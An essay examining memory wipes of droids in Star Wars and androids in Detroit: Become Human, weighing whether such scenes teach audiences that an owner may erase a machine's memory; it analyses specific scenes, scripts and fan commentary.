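# Memory wipes as routine maintenance of owned machines in Star Wars and Detroit: Become Human

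## The scenes and the claim about what they teach

At the end of *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), Senator Bail Organa puts the robots C-3PO and R2-D2 in the care of a ship's captain and tells him to clean them up and have C-3PO's mind wiped. C-3PO cries "Oh, no!" and R2-D2 chuckles, according to IMDb's transcription.

The film belongs to Star Wars, the space adventure that George Lucas began in 1977 and that has since spread into television, novels, comics and games. Its robots are called droids, and people buy, sell and own them. C-3PO is a protocol droid, a talkative, easily frightened machine in human shape that interprets between languages and advises on etiquette. R2-D2 is an astromech droid, a small starship mechanic that communicates in beeps and whistles. Both change owners often. Lucasfilm's *C-3PO Biography Gallery* recounts that a nine-year-old slave named Anakin Skywalker builds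 C-3PO from scrap to help his mother, and that C-3PO later moves with her to the farm of the Lars family. After Anakin's children, Luke and Leia, are born, C-3PO's memory is wiped but R2-D2's is not, and Organa sets C-3PO to work on a diplomatic ship. Years later, scrap traders capture the two droids and sell them to Owen Lars, Luke's uncle. Washington Free Beacon's *Are Droids Slaves?* notes that the characters talk explicitly of droids being "owned" and that C-3PO habitually calls Luke "master".

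Star Wars has never settled whether droids have minds worth worrying about. Pop Culture Detective's video essay *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* quotes Lucas saying in 1977 that he wanted to take two robots and turn them into human beings. He also claimed that droids were not sentient, according to Looper's *Star Wars Needs To Address Its Biggest Droid Problem*, a critic's essay that disagrees with him. The droids on screen fit the first remark much better, since they joke, disobey, grieve and flinch.

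*Detroit: Become Human* is an interactive drama video game by Quantic Dream, written and directed by David Cage and first released in May 2018. The player steers its characters through scenes and makes choices that change what happens later. It is set in Detroit in 2038, where the company CyberLife makes and sells androids, robots that look like people. One playable character is Kara, an android built for housework and childcare. Her owner, Todd Williams, is an unemployed man with a drug habit and a violent temper. She looks after Alice, a little girl who passes for Todd's daughter and turns out much later to be an android herself.

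Kara's story opens as she returns from a repair shop with her memory erased, supposedly after a car hit her. The fan-written Detroit: Become Human Wiki's *A New Home* lists the tasks in the next chapter, where the player makes her wash dishes, take out the rubbish, fetch Todd a beer and clean his bedroom. A player who looks around can discover that Todd broke her himself. When he turns on Alice, Kara can stop obeying and run away with the child. The game's word for an android that acts on its own will is "deviant".

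### What a memory wipe takes and what it leaves

A memory wipe erases what a machine has learned and experienced but leaves its body and basic skills intact. In *Detroit* it is usually called a "reset", and it returns an android to its state when new. After her reset, Kara can still run a household, but she doesn't know the one she is in. C-3PO can still interpret and serve after his wipe, but in the 1977 film he gives no sign of remembering that he once worked on the Lars farm. *The Life of Droids* (Gibbons, Denton and Yu, 2025) treats this as an inconsistency between the films, but the wipe explains it, at least on C-3PO's side.

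An owner would want to erase a machine's memories but keep its skills because he paid for the skills, and the memories may be useless to him, a nuisance, or dangerous.

Memory wipes can be partial or reversible. Archivum's *Memory wipe*, a fan encyclopedia entry useful for little beyond plot details, describes how the bounty hunter Cad Bane kidnaps C-3PO and R2-D2 to get the layout of a government building, then erases only their memory of the kidnapping. In *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), C-3PO loses all his memories, and R2-D2 restores most of them from a backup. Kara can also recover memories after a second reset, which a careful player can avoid altogether.

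The line between memory and personality is much less clear. Asher-Perrin (2013), in *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By*, reads the films as suggesting that droids develop personalities when nobody wipes them, and compares the practice to giving a person a concussion whenever a personality starts to show. Background material for the series supports that reading, since in it regular wipes keep droids from becoming sentient. C-3PO fits the theory badly, because he is as fussy and fearful after his wipe as he was before it. A wipe in Star Wars therefore sometimes destroys a droid's personality and sometimes only its memories, and how bad it looks depends heavily on which of these a viewer has in mind.

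Owners in both works have other ways of dealing with a machine, and people who write about these stories often don't distinguish between them. A droid that has been switched off wakes up with its memories intact, although C-3PO is terrified of being switched off and begs Luke not to "deactivate" him. The critic Erik Sofge makes the distinction in a Slate article that The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Plight of Star Wars’ Droids* (2013) quotes at length. He says people either shut C-3PO's consciousness down for a while when his chatter becomes too much or rearrange it permanently.

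Destroying a machine also destroys its memory unless a copy exists. Kara faces destruction in the 2012 short film from which *Detroit: Become Human* grew. According to the Detroit: Become Human Wiki's *KARA (tech demo)*, a factory operator notices that the newly assembled android is self-aware, takes this for a fault and begins to dismantle her, but she talks him out of it. A machine can also undergo the reverse of a wipe, losing its body but keeping its mind. In *Solo* (2018), the droid L3-37, who campaigns for droid rights, is fatally damaged, and her friends load her mind into their spaceship's computer. Pop Culture Detective considers this a worse fate than death.

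Reprogramming changes what a machine does or whom it obeys. In older tie-in fiction, which Lucasfilm no longer counts as part of the official story, the gangster Jabba the Hutt upgrades the protocol droid 4-LOM's programming and makes him a bounty hunter. 4-LOM later joins the rebels and begins to hope that he can master the Force, the mystical power of the Jedi. A memory erasure then takes away his hopes and friends but leaves the new programming, so he is left a cold, calculating bounty hunter. A restraining bolt, which owners fix to a droid's casing, overrides the droid's will from outside without changing its memory. A droid without its bolt can walk off, as R2-D2 does.

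### Three steps, each of which can fail

The training claim is that scenes of routine wipes lead audiences to see a real AI's memory as its owner's to erase. Nobody seems to have argued for it in that exact form. The closest published version comes from Ilya Somin, a law professor who wrote the 2013 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, and returned to the subject in FEE's *Rogue One and the Moral Costs of War* (2016). Somin describes a "moral blindness" towards droids that the heroes share with most of the audience and perhaps with the filmmakers, and he wonders whether people will one day treat intelligent robots as badly as the characters do. He also says in the essay that the politics of popular culture may affect real political attitudes, but he does not claim that the films cause the blindness, and he has no data on viewers. Gibbons and colleagues come closer to describing a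 mechanism. In an article built around an exhibition of photographs, they argue that the comedy removes any pity for the droids, and they ask whether the spectacle numbs the viewer but do not answer the question.

The claim is true only if the works present wiping as an owner's ordinary upkeep, audiences absorb that as a norm, and they carry the norm over from fictional machines to real AI. The claim can be no more probable than the least probable of these steps, and evidence for one step does little to support the others.

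A close reading of the works can largely settle whether they present wiping as upkeep. The relevant details are who gives the order, how it is worded, whether anyone objects, and whether the story later treats the lost memory as a loss. Plenty of evidence supports the claim. Organa, one of the heroes, mentions the wipe alongside the cleaning. Pop Culture Detective says that people in this universe erase droids' minds "as a matter of course" and that the films portray droid servitude as normal and natural. Even the droids go along with it. In a comic that Ty Alpaugh cites in a student essay, C-3PO accepts that a droid's lot is to serve its master. According to Archivum, the droid BB-8 decides that a fighter's on-board computer has grown too quirky and could do with a wipe.

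But many of the characters who wipe machines in these stories are villains. Cad Bane is a criminal, the Empire often wipes its droids to keep them obedient, and Todd is the most frightening person in Kara's life. Looper distinguishes between what characters believe about droids and what the franchise endorses, and that distinction matters here. The motives are also a problem for the claim. Organa wants to protect a secret about two children, and Todd wants to hide an assault. A wipe can be presented as upkeep when it has another purpose, and an audience that knows the real reason may well notice.

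Only studies of viewers and players can show whether audiences absorb a norm from these scenes. A viewer may learn that wiping droids is normal in *Star Wars*, which is a fact about the plot, or may come to feel that wiping them is acceptable. Only the second supports the training claim. The best test would randomly assign people to see a routine wipe, a wipe staged as a loss, or something unrelated, and then ask them who may erase a machine's memory. It could draw on psychological research into "narrative persuasion," a change of attitude that comes from following a story rather than an argument. Surveys of fans are weaker evidence, because people who already think of robots as appliances may enjoy these stories more comfortably than others do. The choices players make in *Detroit* are also some evidence, though people often choose whatever makes the better story.

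Critics who report that audiences do not care about droids are mostly reporting an impression, though Somin says that he himself gave the matter little thought until he read Sofge's article. He presumes that viewers are insensitive because a droid's artificial nature suggests to them that it cannot really have rights. If he is right, viewers bring the attitude to the film and the film leaves it unchanged, which is a problem for the training claim. A viewer who was untroubled by Organa's order in 2005 may have already believed that machines belong to their owners, and his reaction would look the same as that of someone who had learned the attitude from the film.

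The last step, from C-3PO to a real machine, is the largest. Viewers can accept something in a story without applying it to real life. Real AI also looks very little like the fictional kind. A chatbot's record of past conversations has no face and does not cry out when someone deletes it, so the scene may never come to mind. Pop Culture Detective's essay unintentionally raises another difficulty. It argues that robot stories are usually about exploited human workers, with the robots as stand-ins. If audiences take them that way, whatever they learn is mostly about people, not machines. The claim therefore needs evidence on whether exposure to such fiction predicts what people think an owner may do to a real AI product and how they behave when someone erases one.

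### The possibility that the scenes do the opposite

The same scenes might make people feel sorry for the machine. C-3PO protests, and an order to erase someone who is standing there listening can be more chilling because it is casual. Viewers see much of the first Star Wars film through the droids' eyes, and Pop Culture Detective thinks they empathise with the pair at once. *Detroit* goes further and has the player control the android who has lost her memory. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza observe in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that science fiction authors who take up the question tend to think an AI with humanlike reason and feeling would deserve moral consideration, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake. If these writers tend to hold that view, it would be a little surprising for their stories to lead everyone to the opposite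 one.

The critics are some evidence for this. Asher-Perrin, Sofge and the writer at Looper all watched droids being treated as property and became indignant on the droids' behalf. But they write about films for a living, and Asher-Perrin complains that ordinary viewers gloss over such details.

The training and sympathy explanations predict opposite results, so they can be tested against each other. If the scenes train people to accept memory wipes, those who have seen them should be more willing than others to let an owner erase a machine. If the scenes arouse sympathy, they should be less willing. There may also be no difference, or the two works may have opposite effects. Somin thinks people extend rights more willingly to robots that look like them. An essay in the magazine Nautilus argues that droids are in effect masked, so viewers can easily miss their suffering and can feel close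 to them or distant as it suits them. Kara, by contrast, has a human face, and the player can watch its expression change.

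## C-3PO's wipe and the language of upkeep

The case for calling memory wipes ordinary upkeep in Star Wars rests mostly on two short orders, one from Bail Organa in *Revenge of the Sith* and one from Owen Lars at the dinner table in the 1977 film. Neither man is a villain, and both talk as though they were arranging a chore, but neither wants the wipe because the machine needs it.

### Organa's order

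In IMDb's transcription, Organa tells the ship's captain, Antilles, "Treat them well, clean them up, have the protocol droid's mind wiped," and then leaves. The first two instructions are kind, and he adds the third without a "but" or a word of regret. Someone who heard only his tone would think wiping was part of looking after a droid.

Organa gives the order as the droids' new owner. C-3PO had served Padmé Amidala, Luke and Leia's mother, until her recent death. Antilles receives the order, but the word "have" suggests that he will delegate the job, and the film never shows who does it or how. A British magazine comic from December 2014 covers what the film leaves out. According to the plot summary in Archivum's *Memory Loss*, C-3PO tries to tell Antilles about his misgivings, but a call to the bridge cuts the conversation short, and the captain leaves R2-D2 to carry out the wipe and report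 back.

Nobody asks C-3PO about the wipe or gives him a reason for it. Organa calls him "the protocol droid" in front of him and has left by the time C-3PO says "What?"

The comedy depends on R2-D2. C-3PO predicts disaster so often that his alarm is a running joke. In *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, the published screenplay of the 1977 film, he announces that he and R2-D2 are doomed and wonders whether the scrap traders will melt them down. In Organa's scene he is right to panic, but R2-D2 chuckles at him. If C-3PO's closest companion finds it funny, most viewers will feel free to laugh too. Without the chuckle, the same few words could seem quite nasty.

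In the film's novelization, as quoted on the fan site page *why was 3pos mind wiped but not r2s*, Organa wants the droids "cleaned, polished, and refitted" for Leia. C-3PO is delighted because she is the child of his old master and mistress, and he can "hardly wait to tell her all about her parents!" Organa adds "Have its mind wiped" only after hearing this, so C-3PO's remark clearly prompts the order. In the film, Organa gives all his instructions before C-3PO speaks, and the wipe seems to be just part of taking over two droids.

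The film spends only a few seconds on C-3PO's wipe and treats it as comic relief. Shmoop's *Star Wars* study guide lists the closing scenes in order. Organa, Yoda and Obi-Wan Kenobi settle where the twins will grow up, Organa orders the wipe, and the film cuts to Padmé's funeral procession and then to Darth Vader and the Emperor looking at the half-built Death Star. The funeral is mournful and the wipe is not. No character connects the two, although C-3PO is about to lose every memory of Padmé.

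IMDb marks the exchange as the last lines of the film, so C-3PO's "Oh, no!" is the last thing anyone says. The line comes across as a punchline, despite a prominence that could encourage viewers to feel sorry for him, and the wordless scenes that follow are all about people.

### Owen Lars's order

Owen's first order about the droids, on the afternoon he buys them, is also about cleaning. He tells Luke to take them to the garage and says, "I want them cleaned up before dinner," as Shmoop quotes the film. In the published screenplay, C-3PO lowers himself into a tub of warm oil and says how good it is going to feel.

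While scraping dirt off R2-D2, Luke sets off a recording of Princess Leia asking Obi-Wan Kenobi for help. With C-3PO translating, R2-D2 claims to be Obi-Wan's property. Luke repeats this at dinner and suggests that the droid may have been stolen. Owen dismisses Obi-Wan as a crazy old man and tells Luke to "take that R2 unit to Anchorhead and have its memory erased" the next day, as IMDb quotes the film's dialogue. "That'll be the end of it," he says. "It belongs to us now."

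Both the published screenplay and the *Star Wars* shooting script of March 1976 have "flushed" where the film has "erased". Owen's claim to the droid is also longer in the 1976 script: "I don't care where the droid came from, it belongs to us now." He adds that the last of the family's savings is tied up in the two machines, which makes him easier to understand, as a poor farmer who can't afford to hand his purchase back. Neither line is in the published screenplay.

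Owen, as the buyer, orders Luke to take R2-D2 to Anchorhead, a nearby settlement, where someone Owen doesn't name would erase the droid's memory. It sounds like taking a car to a garage. R2-D2 is in another room, and nobody consults him. Owen says nothing about wiping C-3PO, although Archivum describes him as wanting both droids erased.

Luke half objects by asking what will happen if Obi-Wan comes looking for the droid, but his worry is about another owner's claim, not what R2-D2 might want. He speaks more warmly than his uncle, calling R2-D2 "him" where Owen says "it", though in the 1976 script he asks about Obi-Wan coming to look for "the droid". He never says that the wipe would be a pity, and in the screenplay he answers "Yes, sir" when Owen tells him to get the droids ready for work.

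Owen's reasoning is odd. He has just heard that R2-D2 may be stolen, and he responds by ordering its memory erased, which would do roughly what filing off a serial number does. He justifies the wipe by saying "It belongs to us now," but the droid's memory is the only thing on the farm that contradicts that claim.

R2-D2 doesn't challenge the idea of ownership. He claims to belong to Obi-Wan rather than to himself, though when Luke asks, Obi-Wan can't remember ever owning a droid. C-3PO later scolds R2-D2, telling him that Luke is his "rightful owner". Everyone in the argument, including both machines, assumes that a human gets to decide what happens to R2-D2, and they disagree only about which human.

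Owen and Luke stop discussing the wipe almost at once. Owen says that Obi-Wan died at about the same time as Luke's father, and Luke asks whether the two men knew each other. Luke then argues that the new droids could do his work and let him leave for the academy this year, but Owen wants him to stay for one more harvest. Luke walks out and watches the twin suns set as the music swells. By then the audience's sympathy is with him, and few viewers will be thinking about the astromech in the garage.

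Yet most viewers probably don't want Luke to reach Anchorhead, because they know that R2-D2 is carrying Leia's message and the stolen Death Star plans, and that a wipe would erase both. The film makes the wipe a threat, but mainly to the data. A viewer can hope it never happens without considering whether R2-D2 has any claim to his own memory. R2-D2 escapes the wipe because Luke has already removed his restraining bolt, and the droid sets off that night to find Obi-Wan.

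People may remember an exchange from the scripts that is missing from the film. While Luke and C-3PO are out searching for R2-D2, C-3PO offers to take the blame, and Luke cheerfully agrees that Owen would "probably only deactivate you for a day or so". The University of Illinois Library's *Longer Search for R2-D2* explains that the film-makers cut the sequence for technical reasons. The exchange shows how casually the sympathetic characters treat droids, but it can't have influenced cinema audiences.

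### Upkeep, change of ownership and secrecy

An owner might have a droid wiped as upkeep, to keep it working predictably, with no particular memory in mind. He might also do it because the droid has changed hands and still remembers or obeys someone else, or because it knows something he wants kept secret. The procedure is the same in each case, so the order alone doesn't reveal his motive.

Organa's choice of droid reveals more about his motive, which is secrecy. If he were following a maintenance schedule, or erasing what the droids knew of their previous owner's business, he would have both wiped, since both have been through the same war and have just come to him. He picks only C-3PO, who can't stop talking. *Special Deliveries*, a post on a fan site about deleted scenes, reproduces screenplay pages in which Organa and both droids watch the twins' birth. C-3PO is baffled by it and guesses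 that it must be "some kind of reproductive process", but he has seen who the mother is and heard the children's names. According to Archivum, Organa fears that C-3PO will give away Leia's parentage and make her a target for the Emperor.

Owen's case is more mixed. Ownership is part of his reason, since he says that the droid belongs to the family. But he bought two droids and wants only one of them erased, the one that mentioned Obi-Wan. A stage direction in the published screenplay has him "greatly alarmed" at the name, and a moment later he loses his temper. When Luke asks about his father, Owen tells him to forget it. After Luke leaves, Owen admits to his wife that he is afraid of how much Luke takes after his father. He seems to want the wipe partly to protect a secret, much the same one that Organa protects in the later film.

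Organa can hardly tell Antilles why C-3PO must forget, because the explanation would spread the secret. He needs an order that a ship's captain will carry out without wondering why. A wipe mentioned along with the cleaning would work, if captains hear such orders all the time. The film doesn't establish whether Organa chooses his words as a disguise or simply talks about droids this way. Either way, the scene makes sense only in a world where people routinely have droids wiped.

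The scene supports the first step of the training claim better than Organa's motive would suggest. The wipe is an emergency measure to protect two babies, but Organa describes it as upkeep, and nobody on screen corrects the impression. Viewers who have followed the plot can work out the real reason from the previous scene, but children and viewers who haven't followed it just hear a nice man tell someone to clean the droids and wipe one's memory.

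### The plot hole that the wipe closes

The wipe also solved a continuity problem for the film-makers, according to Screen Rant's *Star Wars* article on the subject. The three prequels, released from 1999 to 2005 and set earlier, put C-3PO close to Anakin's turn to evil. The wipe explains why he mentions none of it to Anakin's son in the 1977 film, set about twenty years later.

Fans had spotted the difficulty before *Revenge of the Sith* came out. A thread on the Straight Dope message board was titled *The Great Droid Amnesia & Other Questions SITH Must Answer*. When Class316 and Spiky (2004) discussed the coming film on the DVD Talk forum, Class316 suggested that the two droids could still know each other after a wipe because somebody had reintroduced them. For fans like these, Organa's line solved a puzzle they had been arguing over for months. They may well have judged the wipe as a plot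 device without considering whether it was a decent thing to do to C-3PO.

Screen Rant goes further and argues that George Lucas planned the wipe from the start. Its evidence is a set of in-character speeches that Lucas wrote in 1977, reproduced in J. W. Rinzler's book *The Making of Star Wars*. The speeches are no longer part of the official story. In one, C-3PO believes that R2-D2 has lost his memory several times but is sure "that horrible fate never befell me". The joke is presumably that C-3PO has lost his memory too and can't know it.

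The speech is weak evidence that Lucas planned the 2005 wipe. By Screen Rant's own account, he had not yet decided that Darth Vader was Luke's father, so the secret that the wipe protects did not exist. C-3PO also claims in the same text to have met R2-D2 only recently, which the prequels contradict. The speech does show that in 1977 Lucas already thought of memory erasure as something droids undergo repeatedly and would dread, and that he found C-3PO's ignorance of it funny. The 2005 scene mixes horror and humor in the same way.

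Continuity explains why C-3PO had to forget, but not the tone of the scene. Lucas could have had Organa apologise, or let C-3PO agree to the wipe for the children's sake. The 2014 comic eventually took the second approach, with C-3PO starting the procedure himself when a spy tries to steal his memories. Either version would have closed the plot hole just as well. The cleaning, the exit and the chuckle were choices, and they are the parts of the scene relevant to the training claim.

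### How often owners wipe droids

No one in either scene mentions a schedule. That detail comes from the novels, comics, reference books and games, including older ones that Lucasfilm now labels "Legends" and no longer treats as official.

The current official material includes plenty of routine wiping, but little of it resembles mechanical upkeep. Archivum records that during the Clone Wars, the conflict that ends in *Revenge of the Sith*, the Republic's standard procedure was to wipe astromech droids after every mission to protect its secrets in case the enemy captured one. Alpaugh cites a 2016 episode of *The Star Wars Show*, Lucasfilm's own web series, for the Empire's use of wipes to keep droids obedient. He also mentions a 2017 short story in which a scrap trader has the job of erasing captured droids' memories, presumably as a dealer would before a sale.

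A wipe can be ordinary upkeep, as when BB-8 thinks the fighter's quirky computer needs one. But in droids, regular wipes mainly prevent independent thought. A mining droid called STALKER-1 went too long without a wipe and turned into a hunter. Droid maintenance in this setting is therefore partly a way for owners to keep their machines from developing minds. This makes the practice look worse to anyone who knows about it, but it also makes wiping seem more sensible to the owner, since a droid that thinks for itself may stop doing its job or start hunting people.

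The older continuity, now Legends, has a purer case of upkeep. Wedge Antilles, a heroic rebel pilot, is distracted in battle by his astromech's screaming, so he has its memory wiped and gives it a new name. He has no secret to protect and no previous owner to worry about, and only wants to get rid of an annoying habit. If the films contained a scene like that, the first step of the training claim would be much easier to defend.

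The only figure offered for how often ordinary owners wipe their droids is a weak one. In the DVD Talk thread, Spiky says that droids typically have their memories wiped "yearly or so" and compares this to Windows 98, an operating system notorious for needing a fresh start. He attributes the idea to discussions in the novels but cites no passage. WhatCulture's list of facts about R2-D2 says that owners "frequently" wipe droids to keep them docile but gives no interval.

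The role-playing guides focus more on what a wipe removes. West End Games published the first Star Wars role-playing game, and its books are now Legends too. *Droid PC's* (cynanbloodbane and KageRyu, 2015) is a forum thread about how to run droid characters. In it, another player quotes the company's guide to droids, which describes a wiped droid as essentially new apart from any modifications and hard-wired skills. KageRyu calls this "essentially death for the character". A player whose droid is wiped loses whatever the character learned through play, which can be months of work.

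Players can also be as brisk about wiping a droid as Owen Lars. In *Droid memory wipes and hidden back ups*, Flintlock Jazz asks for advice because his players want to wipe a droid's head before selling it to a collector. Most of the replies are about which dice to roll and whether anyone could recover the data afterwards. One person recalls that a later edition set the difficulty at 15, to beat with a twenty-sided die plus the character's skill. Somebody else suggests that droids become truly intelligent only with time and experience, and that owners wipe them to prevent this, but nobody objects to the sale. The droid in that game was merchandise, whereas KageRyu was thinking of a droid that somebody at the table had been playing.

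## R2-D2's exemption and the stories that treat a wipe as a loss

Nobody in *Revenge of the Sith* explains why R2-D2 keeps his memory. Bail Organa orders a wipe only for C-3PO, although both droids now belong to his household. Lucasfilm's *R2-D2 Biography Gallery* hints at a reason when it says that Organa has the "chatty" C-3PO's memory erased but leaves R2-D2's intact. Alpaugh argues that R2-D2 is less likely to let a secret slip or to tell it on purpose, as C-3PO happily plans to do in the novelization. Most people also need a translator to understand R2-D2's beeps.

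That is a decent explanation of why Organa worries about C-3PO. It doesn't quite explain why he is so relaxed about R2-D2.

### What each droid knew

The two droids witnessed much the same events, but R2-D2 saw more of the worst ones. Both were present at Anakin and Padmé's secret wedding and at the birth of their twins. After the wedding, Padmé gave R2-D2 to her husband and kept C-3PO, so R2-D2 flew with Anakin through the Clone Wars and kept serving him after he became Darth Vader. According to the *R2-D2 Biography Gallery*, R2-D2 watched Vader strangle Padmé, then helped C-3PO get her aboard her ship. An owner who wanted to destroy the most dangerous record of Vader's family would have wiped R2-D2 first.

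R2-D2's discretion doesn't protect that record from theft, either. Wookieepedia's fan-written article *R2-D2* describes how Cad Bane kidnapped him. R2-D2 gave himself up when he learned that Bane planned to dismantle C-3PO, and Bane took the Senate building's layout from his memory banks. Lucasfilm's *The Clone Wars Rewatch* entry on the episode, "Evil Plans", records that Bane also wiped R2-D2's memory, which fans overlook when they call it untouched. Wookieepedia more carefully says that he never had a "full" wipe.

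Organa may have judged gossip a bigger danger than capture. He may also have thought R2-D2 too useful to wipe, since, according to Wookieepedia, Padmé had used the droid as an unobtrusive recorder in the Senate. R2-D2's memory proves useful again when Leia hides the Death Star plans in it. Decades later, it supplies the data needed to make sense of a partial map to Luke's hiding place, and R2-D2 replays Leia's old message to persuade Luke to come back. Organa couldn't have foreseen these events, but they show how useful a droid with an intact memory is to sequel writers.

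On the set of *Revenge of the Sith*, Lucas told the animation director Rob Coleman that the entire saga is a story R2-D2 tells a hundred years after *Return of the Jedi*. Gizmodo Australia takes the anecdote from Chris Taylor's book *How Star Wars Conquered the Universe*. Taylor adds that this would explain why R2-D2 never makes a mistake, since he would be describing his own exploits. The Independent's *Star Wars* report connects the remark with the wipe, saying that R2-D2 can recount the Clone Wars because he still remembers them. Nothing on screen mentions the idea, so viewers in 2005 saw only that R2-D2 laughed when C-3PO was about to lose his memory.

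### Whether R2-D2 has any claim to his memory

R2-D2's exemption could mean that his memory has value of its own, so that erasing it would wrong him no matter who owned him. Or it may only mean that a series of owners found reasons not to erase it.

Some of the official fiction suggests that R2-D2 himself values his memory. Wookieepedia quotes him telling BB-8 that he sometimes thinks it is his destiny "to see things, to be present". He says he likes hearing and recording war stories. After Luke disappears, R2-D2 spends years in a low-power mode, going through decades of uninterrupted data and "dreaming" of his greatest adventures. If he revisits his memories this way, a wipe would take something from him as well as from his owner.

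But owners don't give that as a reason for sparing a droid. In *Solo*, L3-37's companion Lando Calrissian explains why he doesn't have her wiped: "She has the best damn navigational database in the galaxy." Dork Side of the Force quotes the line in its article on whether droids are property, pets or people. Lando is devoted to L3-37 and devastated by her death, so he may be hiding affection behind a practical excuse. Even so, he evidently expects other people to find the database a better reason than affection.

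C-3PO's treatment is also evidence against any general respect for droids' memories. He remembered the same wedding and many of the same adventures as R2-D2, but Organa ordered his wipe without hesitation. Organa seems to have treated the two differently because of what he could trust each droid to do with its memories, not because of what the memories were worth to the droids.

### Anakin's refusal in "Downfall of a Droid"

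One owner, Anakin, does spare R2-D2 out of love. *The Clone Wars* is an animated series set during the war between the Republic and the Separatists, a breakaway alliance. Its sixth episode, "Downfall of a Droid", first aired on Cartoon Network on 7 November 2008, according to Clone Wars Wiki's *Downfall of a Droid*. Anakin, now a general, crashes his fighter while chasing the Separatist commander Grievous and wakes in the medical bay to learn that R2-D2 is missing.

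In Synnistry's *Star Wars* recap, Anakin asks to go and look for R2-D2. Obi-Wan refuses because R2-D2 is only a droid and Jedi aren't supposed to form attachments. Anakin then confesses that the droid has never had a memory wipe. Obi-Wan is horrified that R2-D2 still carries the Republic's tactics and the locations of its bases, and he changes his mind about the search.

Anakin has broken the Republic's rule that astromechs' memories be wiped after every mission by leaving R2-D2's intact, and Archivum records that the Jedi Council and the military leadership were unhappy about it. They object on security grounds, and Obi-Wan is willing to send someone after R2-D2 only because of the data he carries. In these accounts of the episode, nobody, including Anakin, argues that the rule is unfair to droids.

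Obi-Wan's alarm is justified, because a scavenger named Gha Nachkt has picked up R2-D2 and sells him to Grievous, who has him taken apart to get at the Republic's secrets. But Anakin's loyalty also turns out well. In the following episode R2-D2 sends a distress signal, Anakin rescues him, and R2-D2 defeats his replacement, an astromech nicknamed Goldie who turns out to be a Separatist spy. The opening motto of "Downfall of a Droid" is about trusting your friends, and by the end viewers have good reason to think Anakin was right to ignore the rule.

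Kristin Baver takes that view in her *The Clone Wars Rewatch* entry on Lucasfilm's site. She acknowledges that Anakin's failure to wipe R2-D2 "endangers the entire Republic fleet", but she finds his attachment sweet and calls R2-D2 irreplaceable. She also suspects that Anakin's confession is mostly a ploy to get Obi-Wan's backing for a search. If she is right, Anakin knows that Obi-Wan will back a search to protect military secrets but not to rescue a friend. Lucasfilm's *Downfall of a Droid Episode Gallery* also gives both reasons, saying that R2-D2 was Anakin's friend and that he was full of secrets.

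The episode is mixed evidence for the training claim. Wiping is official routine in the heroes' own army, which supports the first step, but the episode also encourages children to side with a hero who can't bring himself to do it. Anakin is still exercising an owner's discretion, since R2-D2 was a wedding present and keeps his memory because Anakin is fond of him. A less sentimental general could have erased him, and the Council would have approved.

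### Whether remembering made R2-D2 who he is

Fans often attribute R2-D2's stubborn, resourceful character to his long memory. Wookieepedia states as fact that he became adventurous and independent because nobody ever fully wiped or reprogrammed him, though the article has a notice saying it needs cleanup. Dork Side of the Force calls the connection likely. Neither cites anyone who worked on the films.

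Neither Lucas nor Dave Filoni, who supervised *The Clone Wars*, seems to have made the connection in public. According to Dork Side of the Force, Filoni did compare R2-D2 to the family dog and Chopper, a moody astromech from a later series, to a cat. That comparison is about temperament and doesn't depend on whether either droid had been wiped. It also fits Anakin's attitude fairly well, since people can love a dog and still make all the important decisions about its life.

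Lucas's early writing points away from the fans' theory. In a 1977 speech that Screen Rant's *Star Wars* article reproduces, C-3PO says R2-D2 has lost his memory repeatedly. If C-3PO is right, Lucas imagined the droid of the first film as headstrong despite those losses. Taylor also observes that R2-D2 is already "fully formed" when the first prequel begins. In that film he repairs the queen's ship under heavy fire, before he has had the decades of experience that supposedly made him brave.

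R2-D2's character may therefore depend little on his memory, just as C-3PO's fussiness survives Organa's wipe. But a wipe would still harm R2-D2, because he would lose his friends and would not know why a message from Leia or the name Obi-Wan Kenobi should matter to him.

### C-3PO's sacrifice in *The Rise of Skywalker*

C-3PO's second complete wipe on film looks very different from his first. In *The Rise of Skywalker*, the heroes find a dagger with an inscription that could lead them to the Emperor. C-3PO can read it, but his programming forbids him to translate the language of the Sith, the order the Emperor belongs to. His friends take him to Babu Frik, a black-market droid mechanic who can bypass the restriction. Babu warns that this will erase C-3PO's memory ("Droid memory go blank," as quoted on Lucasfilm's page for the film).

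C-3PO reluctantly agrees. The pilot Poe Dameron reminds him that R2-D2 backs up his memory, but C-3PO doesn't trust R2-D2's storage. Before Babu starts work, C-3PO takes a last look at his friends. Lucasfilm had put that moment in the final trailer, using the prospect of his loss to help sell the film.

This time somebody tells C-3PO what will happen and waits for his answer. Losing his memory is also a side effect of the procedure, not its purpose, since none of his friends wants him to forget anything. His consent isn't entirely free, though, because the others have already chosen the plan and brought him to the workshop, and refusing would probably doom them all.

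In StarWars.com's debate column *From a Certain Point of View*, one of the two writers picks C-3PO's memory wipe as the best scene in *The Rise of Skywalker*. He considers C-3PO as brave as Luke facing his nephew in the previous film, and recalls that the droid was built by a slave and went on to serve queens and Jedi. "So much history, gone," he writes. As he mentions, C-3PO had been wiped before. Organa's wipe in *Revenge of the Sith* (2005) had already removed much of that history, including the droid's memories of his maker and of Padmé. The writer's tribute shows how much the staging matters, because R2-D2 chuckles at the first wipe while the second is presented as a hero's sacrifice. The first was arguably the greater loss, since nobody on screen offered to undo it.

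The writer also says that C-3PO doesn't know about the backups when he makes his choice, which isn't quite right, because Poe has just mentioned them. C-3PO knows that a copy may exist but expects it to fail, so his choice is nearly as brave as it would be if he didn't know.

The sadness doesn't last. C-3PO wakes with no idea who his companions are, and the film gets several jokes out of it. He objects to Poe's rudeness because they have "only just met", and he is astonished to be in what he thinks is his first laser battle. The *C-3PO Biography Gallery* treats this part as comedy too, with C-3PO baffled by people who are always shooting or being shot at. As in 2005, viewers may feel sorry for him and laugh at him within a few minutes, though this time they have watched him say goodbye first.

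### "Memory Loss" and "Stories in the Sand"

The 2014 comic "Memory Loss" returns to the wipe Organa ordered and gives C-3PO a farewell that the film didn't include. Youtini, a guide to Star Wars books, credits the comic to writer Christopher Cooper and artist Andres Ponce and lists it under Legends.

The comic begins in the same light tone as the film. R2-D2 finds the order funny, and C-3PO calls him an obsolete garbage masher and tells him to take it seriously. R2-D2 goes off for an oil bath instead. As C-3PO prepares for the wipe, he wonders whether the two of them could have done more to save Padmé. He remembers her wedding and thinks he was happier then. According to Archivum's summary, another protocol droid, who is a spy, then knocks R2-D2 out and comes for C-3PO's memory banks with a blade. C-3PO accidentally tells him about the twins.

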